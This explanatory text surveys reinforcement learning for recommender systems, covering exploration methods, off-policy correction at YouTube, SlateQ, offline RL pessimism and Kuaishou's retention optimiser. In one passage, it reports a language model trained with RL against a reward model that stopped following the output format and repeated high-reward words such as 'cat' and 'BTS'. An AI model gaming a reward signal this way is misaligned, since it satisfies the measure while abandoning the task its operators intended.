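| First 5% | Top-scoring videos | The 90% group and the first 5% group |
| Second 5% | Sampled videos | The 90% group and the second 5% group |

The two models received equal amounts of data, but only one received any from exploration. Viewing time was 0.07% higher in the group with sampled recommendations, a statistically significant difference. Exploration supplied only about a twentieth of that model's data, so the team expected a larger gain when it launched the method for everyone. The result supports exploration as a way to improve predictions, although the gain was still measured in viewing time.

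### Looking several steps ahead

Boltzmann exploration favours items with high predicted appeal, whether or not the system is uncertain about them. Thompson sampling accounts for uncertainty by drawing one plausible value for each item from the range consistent with the data, then showing the item with the highest draw. An item with little data has a wide range, so it is sometimes shown. In their usual bandit form, though, both Thompson sampling and the bonus method described earlier explore only to learn about the immediate response.

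Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*, show how badly this can fail when a reward depends on a series of recommendations. In their example, a user needs ten recommendations in a row from the right one of two genres before giving any feedback, and leaves after ten steps. A teaching site might face something similar if a learner benefits only from a complete course.

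A system that chooses between two genres at random at each of ten steps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so it needs about a thousand sessions on average. In general, T steps take about 2ᵀ sessions. Thompson sampling does no better, because without feedback it is also equally likely to choose either genre. The bonus method never succeeds, because each time it shows one genre, the bonus for the other becomes larger, so it keeps alternating.

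With deep exploration, the system makes one guess about long-run values at the start of a session and follows it to the end. If it knows in advance that one of the two genres will work, it picks the right one half the time and needs two sessions on average, however long the series is. This result depends largely on that prior knowledge. With a hundred genres the system would need far more sessions, and if the right series mixed genres, it would never find it by sticking to one.

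Zhu and Van Roy make such guesses by training ten neural networks to estimate Q, the long-run value of a recommendation. The networks disagree where data are scarce, because each has random noise added to its rewards and contains a random component that training does not change. The system picks one network at the start of a session and follows its estimates throughout. A version that needs less computation, called EpiNet, adds a small network that takes a list of random numbers as an extra input. Each list produces a different set of value estimates, and the system keeps the same list for the whole session.

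The tests used the ten-step example, without the prior knowledge, and two simulators that others had built from real data, one for shopping and one for a game recommender. The figures below are average rewards per session. In the simulators, they were measured on new users, without further training.

| Exploration method | Ten-step example | Shopping | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.00 | 1.0 | 112.2 |
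| Thompson sampling | 0.00 | 6.4 | 119.6 |
| Bonus for uncertainty (Neural LinUCB) | 0.00 | 8.8 | 125.5 |
| Deep exploration, ten networks | 0.59 | 9.8 | 152.3 |
| Deep exploration, EpiNet | 0.71 | 13.8 | 178.9 |

EpiNet beat the best short-sighted method by 58% in shopping and 43% in games. But the simulated shoppers came back for ten sessions each during training, however poor their recommendations were. A real person might not return after a whole session spent on a wrong guess, and this risk is greater for deep exploration than for a method that inserts an occasional experiment. Zhu and Van Roy present their results as a proof of concept, and a live test would have to include the users who leave.

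### RecoMind's exploration on simulated users

RecoMind avoids that drawback by exploring only in simulation. Its simulator is built from the existing response-prediction model, which was trained on 700 million sessions. At each step, the policy has an 80% chance of recommending the video with the highest estimated long-run value. Otherwise, it samples from the top quarter of the available videos, using a softmax that favours the best of them. In a small test with 100 users and 100,000 videos, this worked better than ε-greedy, a pure softmax or the same method without the top-quarter restriction.

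In a simulator, the policy can try millions of poor recommendations without showing them to real users. It can also find sequences of videos that the existing ranker would never choose. But it learns nothing new about people, because every simulated response comes from a model trained on the old log. If that model wrongly predicts that nobody wants a certain kind of video, exploration in the simulator will reproduce the error.

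Ben Ayed and colleagues then tested the finished policy in a live experiment with 40 million users. Compared with the control group, people watched 8.85% more videos, watched 15.81% more for at least ten seconds and saved 3.69% more. The test compared whole policies, so we can't tell how much exploration contributed. Platforms usually combine several predictions to rank videos, but the control policy used only the predicted chance of a save, so the gain over an ordinary ranker might be smaller. The new policy's training reward was also based on saves, but saves rose less than views. Saves per video watched fell by about 5%, and the gain in total saves came from longer sessions.

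### Exploration guided by language models

A language model can also suggest interests that don't appear in the log. It has learned from text that people who photograph their dogs might enjoy wildlife documentaries, even if the recommender has never tried that combination. In three papers from 2025 and 2026, teams at Google and YouTube tested this idea on video platforms with billions of users. In each, the language model proposes a topic, and a conventional recommender picks the videos within it.

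Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, began with a language model that takes two of a user's interests and suggests a new one. The platform computes suggestions in advance for every pair of interests, so it doesn't have to run the model at each visit. The team had trained the model on fewer than 8,000 examples to preserve its general knowledge, but some of its suggestions had no sensible connection to the user's interests. Adding more examples from the log seemed unlikely to help, because the model already repeated its training examples about 40% of the time.

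The team next tried to improve the suggestions with RL, using a reward model that predicted users' responses. After 5,000 steps, the share of outputs in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept suggesting words that earned high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". The final system keeps the suggesting model as it was before RL. That model generates five times as many topics as the system needs, and a second language model picks the ones users are most likely to enjoy.

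Because likes are rare, that second model learns from pooled feedback. For each pair of interests and each suggested topic, the team combined the responses of all the users concerned, dropped cases with too little feedback and rounded the scores to allow for sampling error. In live tests, users finished more of the recommended videos and engaged with more topics than they did with the original suggestions. The recommendations were slightly less novel than the original ones, but still more novel than those of any other model in the system. The increase in topics was larger among more active users, and the team suggests this may be because they had supplied more of the feedback.

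*Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model frames from the video a user was watching. The model then suggested a neighbouring topic, meaning one in the same broad category but a different narrow one. The team chose neighbouring topics because logged satisfaction was higher for them than for closely similar videos. However, the existing recommender had selected the logged videos, and it may have strayed from the narrow topic only when its confidence was high. The live test is better evidence. Over more than 30 days, the method increased the number of people who used the platform for more than ten minutes a day and the number of different videos they engaged with.

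Wang, Huang and colleagues ran the most recent test, using the interest labels from their survey. For each user, a small language model summarises several existing interests and suggests new ones related to them. At each request, the system picks one existing and one new interest at random and finds videos for both. In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both increases were statistically significant, but they combine the effects of existing and new interests, and no group received only the new ones.

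Videos from the new interests appeared on screen 40.91% less often than videos from the existing ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the platform's ranker is poor at bringing up unfamiliar material. The figures would look the same, though, if the ranker had been stricter with the new topics and let through only the strongest candidates. The platform could tell the two explanations apart by showing a random sample of the videos the ranker rejected, much as Kuaishou did.

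The number of users with several lasting new topics also rose by 0.03%. The team counts this as a success because passing discoveries had become long-term interests. As with the user who moved from cooking to football, this figure can't show whether the recommendations created these interests or only uncovered existing ones.

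## Training on records of past recommendations

A recommender can't practise as a board-game program trained by RL can, by playing millions of games against itself, because only real people can reveal how they respond to a video they have never been recommended. Chen and colleagues judged that simulated users would not be realistic enough to train YouTube's REINFORCE candidate generator. The system also couldn't learn from each response as it arrived, because it collected new data every several hours and training changed the policy many times before engineers deployed the next version.

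The generator therefore learned mostly from logs. Earlier versions of it had produced some of the records, and other recommenders on the site, with very different policies, had produced others. Researchers call this off-policy learning. The behaviour policy, written β, is the recommender or mixture of recommenders that produced the log. Robotics engineers often avoid relying on data from very different policies by changing a policy only slightly, collecting fresh data and repeating. Chen and colleagues rejected this approach for YouTube because the catalogue and people's habits change quickly and feedback takes a long time to accumulate.

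### The REINFORCE gradient

REINFORCE changes a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. Take a single state, and let R(a) be the return after recommending item a. The expected return is

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

where the sum runs over all items. The probabilities π(a) depend on the weights of the neural network. The gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which to change those weights so that J rises fastest:

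∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

No system can calculate this sum, because it knows R(a) only for items it has shown. But calculus gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), so the gradient can also take the form

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over items drawn from π, so the system can estimate it by recommending items according to π, observing each return and averaging R(a) ∇log π(a). For a whole session, the average also runs over the states that users reach.

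In the simplest case, the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score per item. Each step raises the score of the item shown, a, by ηR(1 − π(a)), where η is a small step size, R is the return and π(a) is the probability of showing that item. It lowers the score of every other item j by ηRπ(j). If the item had a 10% chance of appearing, the return was 4 and η was 0.1, its score rises by 0.36. Higher returns produce larger steps, so over many recommendations the policy moves towards items that people respond to well.

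### How an uncorrected learner copies the old system

This works only if π itself chose the items. Chen and colleagues simulated a case where an older system chose them from ten items, numbered 1 to 10, each with a reward equal to its number. The user's state never changes, so the best policy always recommends item 10. The older system favoured the worst items, showing item i with probability (11 − i)/55.

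Plain REINFORCE, trained on this log, settles on

π(i) = r(i)β(i) / Σ r(j)β(j)

Each item's share is proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The formula gives these results for five of the ten items:

| Item (and its reward) | Share under the old system | Share learned without correction | Share learned with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
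| 3 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Average reward, all ten items | 4.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

Item 10 earns ten times as much reward as item 1 but appears a tenth as often in the log, so the uncorrected learner recommends the two equally. The learner's average reward is 5.5, the same as picking items at random. A longer log wouldn't help, because the formula depends only on the proportions of items in the log. On a real platform, the same bias would favour videos because the last recommender showed them often.

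### Importance weights

The remedy is to multiply each record's contribution by an importance weight:

w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

Suppose the new policy starts by giving each of the ten items a 10% chance. A record of item 10 then has a weight of 0.1 ÷ (1/55), or 5.5, and a record of item 1 has a weight of 0.55. Since β × π/β = π, each item counts as much, on average, as if the new policy had chosen the recommendations. With these weights, the learner in the simulation converges on item 10. It could not do so if the old system had never shown item 10, because there would be no records of that item to weight.

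Sessions are harder to correct, because the return after a recommendation also depends on what the system showed next. An exact weight multiplies the ratio for the current recommendation by the ratios for all later ones, and by another ratio for how likely each policy was to bring the user to the current state. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten ratios of one half to about 0.001, so a few records can dominate the update.

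YouTube keeps only the ratio for the current recommendation. This one-step approximation makes the estimate much less noisy but slightly biased, because the returns still come from sessions in which the old system chose the later recommendations. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that bounds the error according to how much the two policies differ. The approximation is therefore safest when the new policy is similar to the old one, which is also when correction is least needed. Matveev and colleagues found one ratio insufficient for their music recommender and used several, a method that a later section explains.

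The weights also require β, which YouTube's logs did not record. Several recommenders had contributed to the logs, including some that the team did not control and some that always showed the same item in a given state. The team therefore trained a second softmax to predict which item the log would contain, using the user state that the main network had already computed. They trained it on all the recommended videos, including those that nobody clicked, because leaving those out would have distorted the estimate of what the old systems showed. They also kept this training from changing the user state, so that predicting the old recommenders would not interfere with learning the new policy.

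Such an estimate can account only for what the state contains. If an old recommender promoted football videos on match days, but the state doesn't record that there was a match, the learner will attribute to the videos clicks that the match caused. More generally, Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome.

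### Capping the weights

Even a single ratio can be very large. Suppose the old system showed a video once in 1,000 recommendations and the new policy would show it once in ten. Each record of that video then has a weight of 100, so one accidental click counts as 100 clicks. Chen and colleagues limit this effect by replacing w with min(w, c), where c is a fixed cap. In production they set c to e³, or about 20.

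In this example, the cap reduces the video's contribution to the variance of the average weight by a factor of about 25. But the video now counts as if the new policy would show it once in 50 recommendations instead of once in ten, and collecting more data will not remove that bias. A lower cap makes training steadier but biases it further towards what the old system tended to recommend.

The best cap depends on the system. Matveev and colleagues got their best results with a cap of only 0.5. At that level, every record with a ratio above 0.5 counts equally, and the correction mainly reduces the influence of tracks that the new policy would rarely play. When they removed the weights, three offline estimates of the policy's value became worse. But the uncorrected policy was better at reproducing the recommendations that had earned high returns in the log, so a test of that ability alone would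 have favoured the wrong version.

Large weights can also be controlled without a hard cap. YouTube's engineers tried rescaling the weights within each batch, and penalising the new policy for moving away from the old one, but saw no further improvement. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares three alternatives to a hard cap. Its own method, derived from a mathematical bound on how well a policy will perform beyond its training data, produced better policies than the other two, and by a wider margin when the system that produced the log had performed badly.

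### Recommending sixteen items instead of one

The gradient so far assumes that the system shows a single item. With enough training, such a policy puts nearly all its probability on the best item and no longer ranks the rest well, so it can't choose several good items for a page. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the objective to the return from a set of items, assuming that a user interacts with at most one item in the set and that an item's expected return doesn't depend on the others.

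Suppose the system draws K items independently from π and removes duplicates. An item with probability π of coming up in one draw has a probability

α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

of appearing on the page. Replacing π with α in the objective changes the gradient by the rate at which α rises with π, which is

dα/dπ = K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

The top-K correction multiplies each REINFORCE step by this number, as well as by the importance weight. For K = 16, the multiplier behaves as follows:

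| Chance of the item in one draw | Chance that it appears on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.10 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.30 | 99.7% | 0.08 |

Training strongly increases the probability of a promising item that the policy still rarely chooses. Once the item is almost certain to appear, this effect nearly disappears, and other good items can gain probability.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a second simulation, in which the system could show two of ten items. One item had a reward of 10, another had 9 and the other eight had 1 each. The policy put almost all its probability on the best item with the ordinary correction, but with K = 2 it also gave the second-best a substantial share. Solving the new objective exactly gives about 53% for the best item, 47% for the second and nothing for the rest.

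### What happened on YouTube

The team then ran a series of live A/B tests. The candidate generator was one of many on the site, and a separate ranker made the final selection, so changing this generator could affect only part of what people saw. The test and control models used the same reward, summed over 4 to 10 hours.

| Version tested | Compared with | Change in viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | No correction | Not statistically significant |
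| Importance weights and top-K, K = 16 | Importance weights alone | +0.85% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% |
| Cap of e⁵ (about 148) | Cap of e³ (about 20) | −0.52% |

These effects cannot be added together to get a total gain, because the team adopted the improvements one at a time and each became part of the system that supplied data for later tests. The loss from the looser cap suggests that noise was a problem even with YouTube's quantity of data. Chen and colleagues think the policy may have overfitted to a few logged videos that happened to earn high rewards.

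The importance weights nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the control model's favourites, much as the ten-item simulation would suggest. People also watched 0.53% more videos, a statistically significant increase that the team took as a sign of greater enjoyment. But total viewing time did not change significantly, so people probably spent slightly less time on each video. This could have happened because more people found something they liked or because more people gave up on videos early. The top-K correction increased viewing time but reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

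### Learning values instead

A system can also learn from logs by estimating Q(s, a), the long-run value of each recommendation, and then showing the items with the highest values. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, takes one logged step at a time. The user was in state s, the system showed item a, the reward was r and the next state was s′. The update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

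where η is again a step size and the maximum runs over all items a′ that the system could show next. The part in square brackets is the target. It is "bootstrapped", which means that it combines an observed reward with another of the system's own estimates. The system therefore doesn't have to wait for the session to end. Nor does this update need an importance weight, because a record shows what followed item a no matter which recommender chose it.

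On the site with videos A and B from the first section, the system's estimates were 3.3 for A and 3.8 for B after a period of always showing A. Suppose a user now watches B, which earns a reward of 0.8, and stays on the site, where the log shows that A was recommended next. With γ = 1, the Q-learning target is 0.8 + 3.8 = 4.6, because Q-learning assumes that the system will next choose the option with the higher estimate.

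A related method, SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), uses the item that actually came next, so its target is 0.8 + 3.3 = 4.1. SARSA estimates the value of the policy that produced the log, while Q-learning aims to estimate the value of the best policy directly.

*DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports an early large test of the Q-learning approach, in a recommender for a commercial news app. The reward combined clicks with a small bonus for users who came back often, and the system updated its network every hour. The discount factor γ was 0.4, so a reward three steps ahead counted for 6.4% of its value. In a one-month live test with 64,610 users, a version that ignored future rewards had a click rate of 1.00%. Including them raised the rate to 1.11%, and the full system, which added a new exploration method, reached 1.13%. The best of the older methods reached 0.85%.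 The published table gives no margins of error, so it is hard to judge the smaller differences.

Value-based methods can be unstable when a neural network supplies the estimates, because every update to the network also changes the targets it is trained to match. A common precaution is to calculate the targets with a separate copy of the network that is updated only at intervals. Chen and colleagues chose REINFORCE for YouTube partly because of this instability. Rawat warns that RL algorithms in general can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure.

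### SlateQ

Q-learning on whole slates runs into the problem of size described in the first section. Ie and colleagues call their solution SlateQ. Under their two assumptions, that the user picks at most one item and that only this pick affects the reward and the next state, the value of slate A is

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q(s, i)

Here P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from the slate, and Q(s, i) is the long-run value if they do.

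Ie and colleagues give an example with three videos and a slate that holds two. Each option has an appeal score, and the user picks it with probability equal to its score divided by the total for the slate. Picking nothing is also an option, with a score of 1 and a value of 0. Video a has a score of 2 and a value of 0.8, while b₁ and b₂ each have a score of 1 and a value of 1.

| Slate | Chance that the user picks a video | Long-run value of the slate |
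|---|---|---|
| a and b₁ | 3/4 | (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 2/3 | (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/3 = 0.67 |

The slate with video a gets more picks but has a lower long-run value, because a draws attention away from a better video. Video a also has the highest product of score and value, so simple methods that rank by that product, or add the best item one place at a time, include it and miss the best slate. Ie and colleagues show that solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds the best slate in a reasonable time.

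The experiments compared the methods on simulated users with limited time, which ran out more slowly when they watched high-quality videos. The average return per session was 159.2 with random slates, 166.3 with a myopic recommender, 168.4 with SARSA and simple ranking, and 174.6 with Q-learning and exact optimisation. In a separate run, a version of Q-learning that treated each of 1,140 possible slates as a single action did worse than SARSA with SlateQ and took about six times as long to train. The simulated users' interests also shifted with what they watched. A policy could therefore increase its return by steering users towards topics with better videos, and the designers built the simulation partly to test whether RL would learn to do this.

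Q-learning's advantage depended on accurate predictions of what users would pick. When Ie and colleagues made the simulated users choose by a different rule from the one the system assumed, SARSA with simple ranking scored 166.8, slightly more than the 166.5 for the comparable version of Q-learning. Q-learning uses the mistaken predictions to find the best next slate during training, whereas SARSA searches for the best slate only when it serves recommendations. *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025), a preliminary simulation study, found Q-learning consistently better at getting users to play items. It attributes the difference to SARSA counting exploratory recommendations, including bad ones, in its estimates of future value.

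The live YouTube test described earlier used SARSA and the simple ranking. Engagement increased, but the paper shows the size of the increase only in a graph. The gain came mainly from items near the top of the slate, and the first three positions accounted for about 95% of engagement. The result supports the decomposition and the use of long-run values in ranking, but Ie and colleagues did not test full Q-learning or exact slate optimisation on real users.

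### Combining a policy with a value estimate

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic. In REINFORCE, the size of a step depends on the return that happened to follow a recommendation, which varies a great deal between users. An actor-critic method usually replaces it with an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an item is than the policy's average choice in the same state. If the average return in a state is 8, the update for an item worth 9 is proportional to 1 rather than 9, and the policy becomes less likely to recommend an item worth 7. Using the advantage makes training less noisy, but any error in the critic affects the policy's updates.

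Two members of YouTube's REINFORCE team later helped apply this approach to recommendation in *Off-Policy Actor-critic for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022). *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live-stream Recommendation* (2024) describes a system whose critic learns to predict observed rewards as well as long-run values, so that errors in the bootstrapped targets accumulate less. The system also processes different groups of users separately, because interest in live streams varies so much from person to person.

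### Why rarely shown items look too good

Overestimation is a more serious problem than noise when Q-learning is trained on a fixed log. *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that the system learns values from the few items in the log but then has to evaluate every item it could show. Its estimates for items with little or no data are unreliable, and the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select those that are too high.

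Suppose 1,000 rarely shown items all have a true value of 5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 8.2. Training then uses that inflated figure in the target for the previous state. If this happened at every state and the discount factor γ were 0.9, the average overestimate would grow to about 29.

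A system that learned from live users would show the overvalued items, get poor responses and lower its estimates, but one that learns only from a log never gets this correction. DRN's method, double Q-learning, reduces the problem by using one set of weights to choose the best next item and another to estimate its value. If one set overvalues an item by chance, the other may give a more accurate estimate. This helps less if both sets have learned from the same few records, because they may share the same errors.

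### Pessimism and its cost

Offline RL, which trains on a fixed log without collecting more data, usually deals with overestimation by being pessimistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the principle as the reverse of the bonuses that encourage exploration. Instead of adding to an estimate because it is uncertain, the system subtracts a penalty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

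where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If video X has a predicted reward of 6 with an uncertainty of 4, and video Y has 5 with an uncertainty of 1, then with λ = 1 their adjusted rewards are 2 and 4. The system recommends Y. If X really was worth 6, it has given up something better and will not find out.

*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the best-known ways to apply the principle. BCQ limits the policy to choices similar to those in the log. CQL lowers the estimated value of choices that the log doesn't contain. MOPO trains a model of the users and subtracts the uncertainty penalty from its predicted rewards. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) presents a more recent method, which trains on actions that score well even at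 the low end of their plausible range of values, to reduce the error in the training targets.

Pessimism also provides a mathematical guarantee. If MOPO's penalty is large enough to cover the errors in the user model, the learned policy's true return is lower than any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's penalty. Suppose a good policy would have a return of 20 and a penalty of only 1.5, because its recommendations are common in the log. The learned policy's return will then be at least 17. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this is useful because the log only has to cover one good policy well, whereas guarantees without pessimism require it to cover every policy under consideration. Neither kind of guarantee helps much if the old recommender never showed the items that users would have liked best.

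In recommendation, pessimism tends to make popular items more popular, because the items with the least uncertainty are the ones that the old system showed most. Gao and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. The problem matters less in robotics. The importance weights at YouTube had the opposite effect, moving recommendations towards less exposed videos.

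They also looked for signs that repetition drives people away, using Kuaishou's video logs and more than a billion plays on the music service Last.fm. Among people who watched or listened about equally often, those who got more of the same categories or artists were generally less likely to return the next day. This is only a correlation, and people who are losing interest in an app may also use it more narrowly.

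The team's own method, DORL, keeps the uncertainty penalty but adds a bonus for reaching states where the old system recommended a wide variety of items. This lets the policy be less cautious where the log contains more varied evidence.

### DARLR's changing penalty

*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) revises the predicted rewards and the penalties while the policy learns, whereas DORL keeps them fixed. It first uses the log to train a model that predicts how every user would respond to every item. A recommendation policy then learns by interacting with this model. Before each interaction, a second policy, the selector, picks a group of other users as references. The selector is rewarded for choosing users whose predicted tastes resemble the current user's and, to a lesser extent, for choosing users who differ from one another.

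DARLR replaces the predicted reward for the item with the average prediction for the reference users. It then sets the penalty to

uncertainty = |new prediction − previous prediction| / (similarity + diversity)

where similarity and diversity are scores for the reference group. Suppose the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the two scores add up to 1, the uncertainty is 0.4, and with λ = 0.5 the adjusted reward is 0.3. If the group is a poor match and the scores add up to only 0.4, the uncertainty is 1 and the adjusted reward is 0. A large revision therefore makes the system cautious unless it comes from a group that represents the user well. The final reward also includes DORL's bonus for variety.

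The team tested the policies on four public datasets. The figures below are average total rewards per simulated session. ROLeR is an earlier method that revises the predicted rewards once, before the policy starts learning. The last row shows a policy trained directly on the responses used for testing.

| Method | KuaiRand (videos) | KuaiRec (videos) | Coat (shopping) | Yahoo (music) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
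| CQL | 2.0 | 2.5 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| DORL | 11.9 | 20.5 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| ROLeR | 13.5 ± 1.5 | 33.2 ± 2.6 | 76.2 ± 2.1 | 68.4 ± 1.9 |
| DARLR | 13.8 ± 1.9 | 35.2 ± 2.8 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 68.5 ± 1.9 |
| Trained on the test responses | 14.4 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 68.9 |

DARLR has the highest average of the offline methods on all four, but its lead over ROLeR is always within the published ranges. This is therefore weak evidence that revising rewards throughout training works better than revising them once. DARLR's results depend heavily on how it chooses reference users. Removing the selector's reward for similarity cut the total on KuaiRec from 35.2 to 15.8, while removing only its reward for diversity cut it to 34.2.

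The large gap between CQL and the newer methods on the video datasets comes partly from the rules of the test. Simulated sessions on those datasets ended as soon as a category came up again within a few recommendations, which cut off cautious policies that kept to familiar material. On KuaiRand, CQL's sessions lasted 9 steps and DARLR's about 29. On the shopping and music datasets, every method reached the limit of 30 steps, and DARLR's lead over CQL was only 13% and 10%. Real users who tire of repetition don't all leave at the same point, so the size of the advantage on a live platform would depend on how much repetition they tolerate. The team did not run a live test.

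## Learning from rewards that arrive hours or days later

The systems described so far learn mainly from what users do within a session. Platforms often care more about retention, which they can measure only hours or days later. By then the user has seen dozens of recommendations. Any of them may have contributed to the return visit, or the user may have come back because a friend sent a link. In RL, working out which earlier actions led to an outcome is called the credit-assignment problem.

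Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring the long-term effect of a single recommendation to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects someone's lifelong health. Suppose 60% of users return the next day, and one good video raises that chance by 0.01 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for likes, telling this video apart from an ordinary one would take about 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0001², or 384 million, showings of each.

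Recommendations also depend on one another. Maystre and colleagues ask what should get the credit when someone becomes a regular listener to a podcast: the recommendation that introduced it, the later reminders, or the playlist that came before. Introducing a podcast may be worth little if the app never shows it again. At Spotify, where they developed their system, different teams control the home page, the search results and the playlists, and each team optimises its own part for immediate results.

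### What discounting does to a late reward

With a discount factor of 0.9 per request, a return visit 20 requests later counts for 0.9²⁰, or 12% of its value, and one 40 requests later counts for 1.5%. The user may value the two visits equally, but the recommender learns almost nothing from the later one.

Discounting can even reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a system tries to minimise the time until users return, and a user always stays away for ten hours. Measured from the start of the session, the discounted wait is 1.2 hours if the session lasts 20 requests and 0.15 hours if it lasts 40. The system appears to have cut the wait by almost 90% just by keeping the user on the app longer.

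Raising the discount factor towards 1 helps only up to a point. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) notes that thousands of user events may separate a recommendation from its effect on retention. Even with a discount factor of 0.99 per event, a reward 1,000 events away keeps only 0.004% of its value. A factor of exactly 1 would keep the full reward, but also the noise from everything that happened in between. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* proposes moving each reward to the earlier events that explain it, without changing the total reward, before discounting. How well this works depends on how accurately the method identifies those events.

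### How Kuaishou's RLUR optimises return time

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first systems to optimise retention directly on a short-video app. Kuaishou uses the system, called RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), in its main app.

RLUR selects videos indirectly, by weighting the predictions of eight models that Kuaishou already had. These models predict responses to each video, such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. At each request, RLUR's policy uses the user's profile and recent behaviour to set each model's weight between 0 and 4. The app then ranks the videos by the weighted sum of the predictions, much as X does, and shows the top six. The policy might put more weight on likely follows for one user and on watch time for another. Choosing eight numbers is a far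 smaller problem than choosing among millions of videos, but RLUR can distinguish between videos only where the eight models' predictions differ.

The main target is the time between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. RLUR tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the wait after the current session, T₂ the wait after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95, but it applies only when a session ends. Within a session the discount is 1, so the coming wait counts in full at every request, however long the session is. The wait after the tenth session still counts for 63%. This removes the incentive to stretch sessions that per-request discounting creates. It does not show which request made the difference, which the system has to learn by comparing many sessions.

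RLUR is an actor-critic method with two critics. One estimates future waiting time before users return, and the other estimates immediate rewards. These rewards combine watch time in seconds, the number of interactions, and a bonus for unusual user histories that encourages exploration. Immediate responses are useful as a more frequent signal because they tend to go with quicker returns. Cai and colleagues keep the critics separate so that the frequent signal does not interfere with learning from the rare one. The policy is trained to lower the first estimate and raise the second.

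Waiting times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, so RLUR divides each actual wait by a predicted one. A separate model estimates the probability that a user will return within a threshold, set so that 60% of waits are shorter. The predicted wait is the threshold multiplied by the probability that the user takes longer than that to return. This product is a lower bound on the average wait.

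Suppose the threshold is 12 hours. A regular user with an 80% chance of returning within that time has a predicted wait of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 hours, and an occasional user with a 20% chance has a predicted wait of 9.6 hours. If the regular user returns after 3 hours and the occasional user after 9, their normalised waits (actual divided by predicted) are 1.25 and 0.94. The occasional user's return counts as the better result, although it took three times as long. RLUR caps the ratio at 3 so that one very long absence does not dominate an update.

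The two critics have equal weights of 1.0 in the live system. But a minute of watching adds 60 to the immediate reward, while the normalised wait is at most 3 per session. Unless the engineers also rescaled the critics, which the paper does not mention, watch time may have influenced the policy more than retention did.

Kuaishou trains one policy for very active users and another for less active users, because very active users come back soon whatever the app shows them and supply most of the data. Training also gives less weight to logged records when the new policy differs greatly from the one that produced them. This difference grows when feedback takes hours or days to arrive.

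Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR on a simulator built from KuaiRand, with separate models of how users respond, when they leave and on which day they return. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a common way to tune ranking weights, tries many settings, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. TD3 is a standard actor-critic algorithm. The basic version of RLUR learns return time without the other techniques.

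| Method | Average days until return | Share returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Basic RLUR, next return only (γ = 0) | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Basic RLUR, later returns too (γ = 0.9) | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Looking beyond the next return helped, but the other techniques together helped more. The table gives no margins of error, and the team did not test the techniques one by one.

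In the live experiment, RLUR replaced CEM for a random group of users. After about 100 days, app opens were 0.45% higher than in the control group, daily users 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% difference in retention is statistically significant on such a platform. Still, the simulator had predicted a 5.3% gain in next-day retention, about a hundred times what RLUR achieved with real users.

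Small percentages can matter at this scale. *SWIM* (2026) reports that the app has more than 400 million daily users, so 0.2% would be about 800,000 people a day. It also reports that a different improvement raised seven-day retention by 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%).

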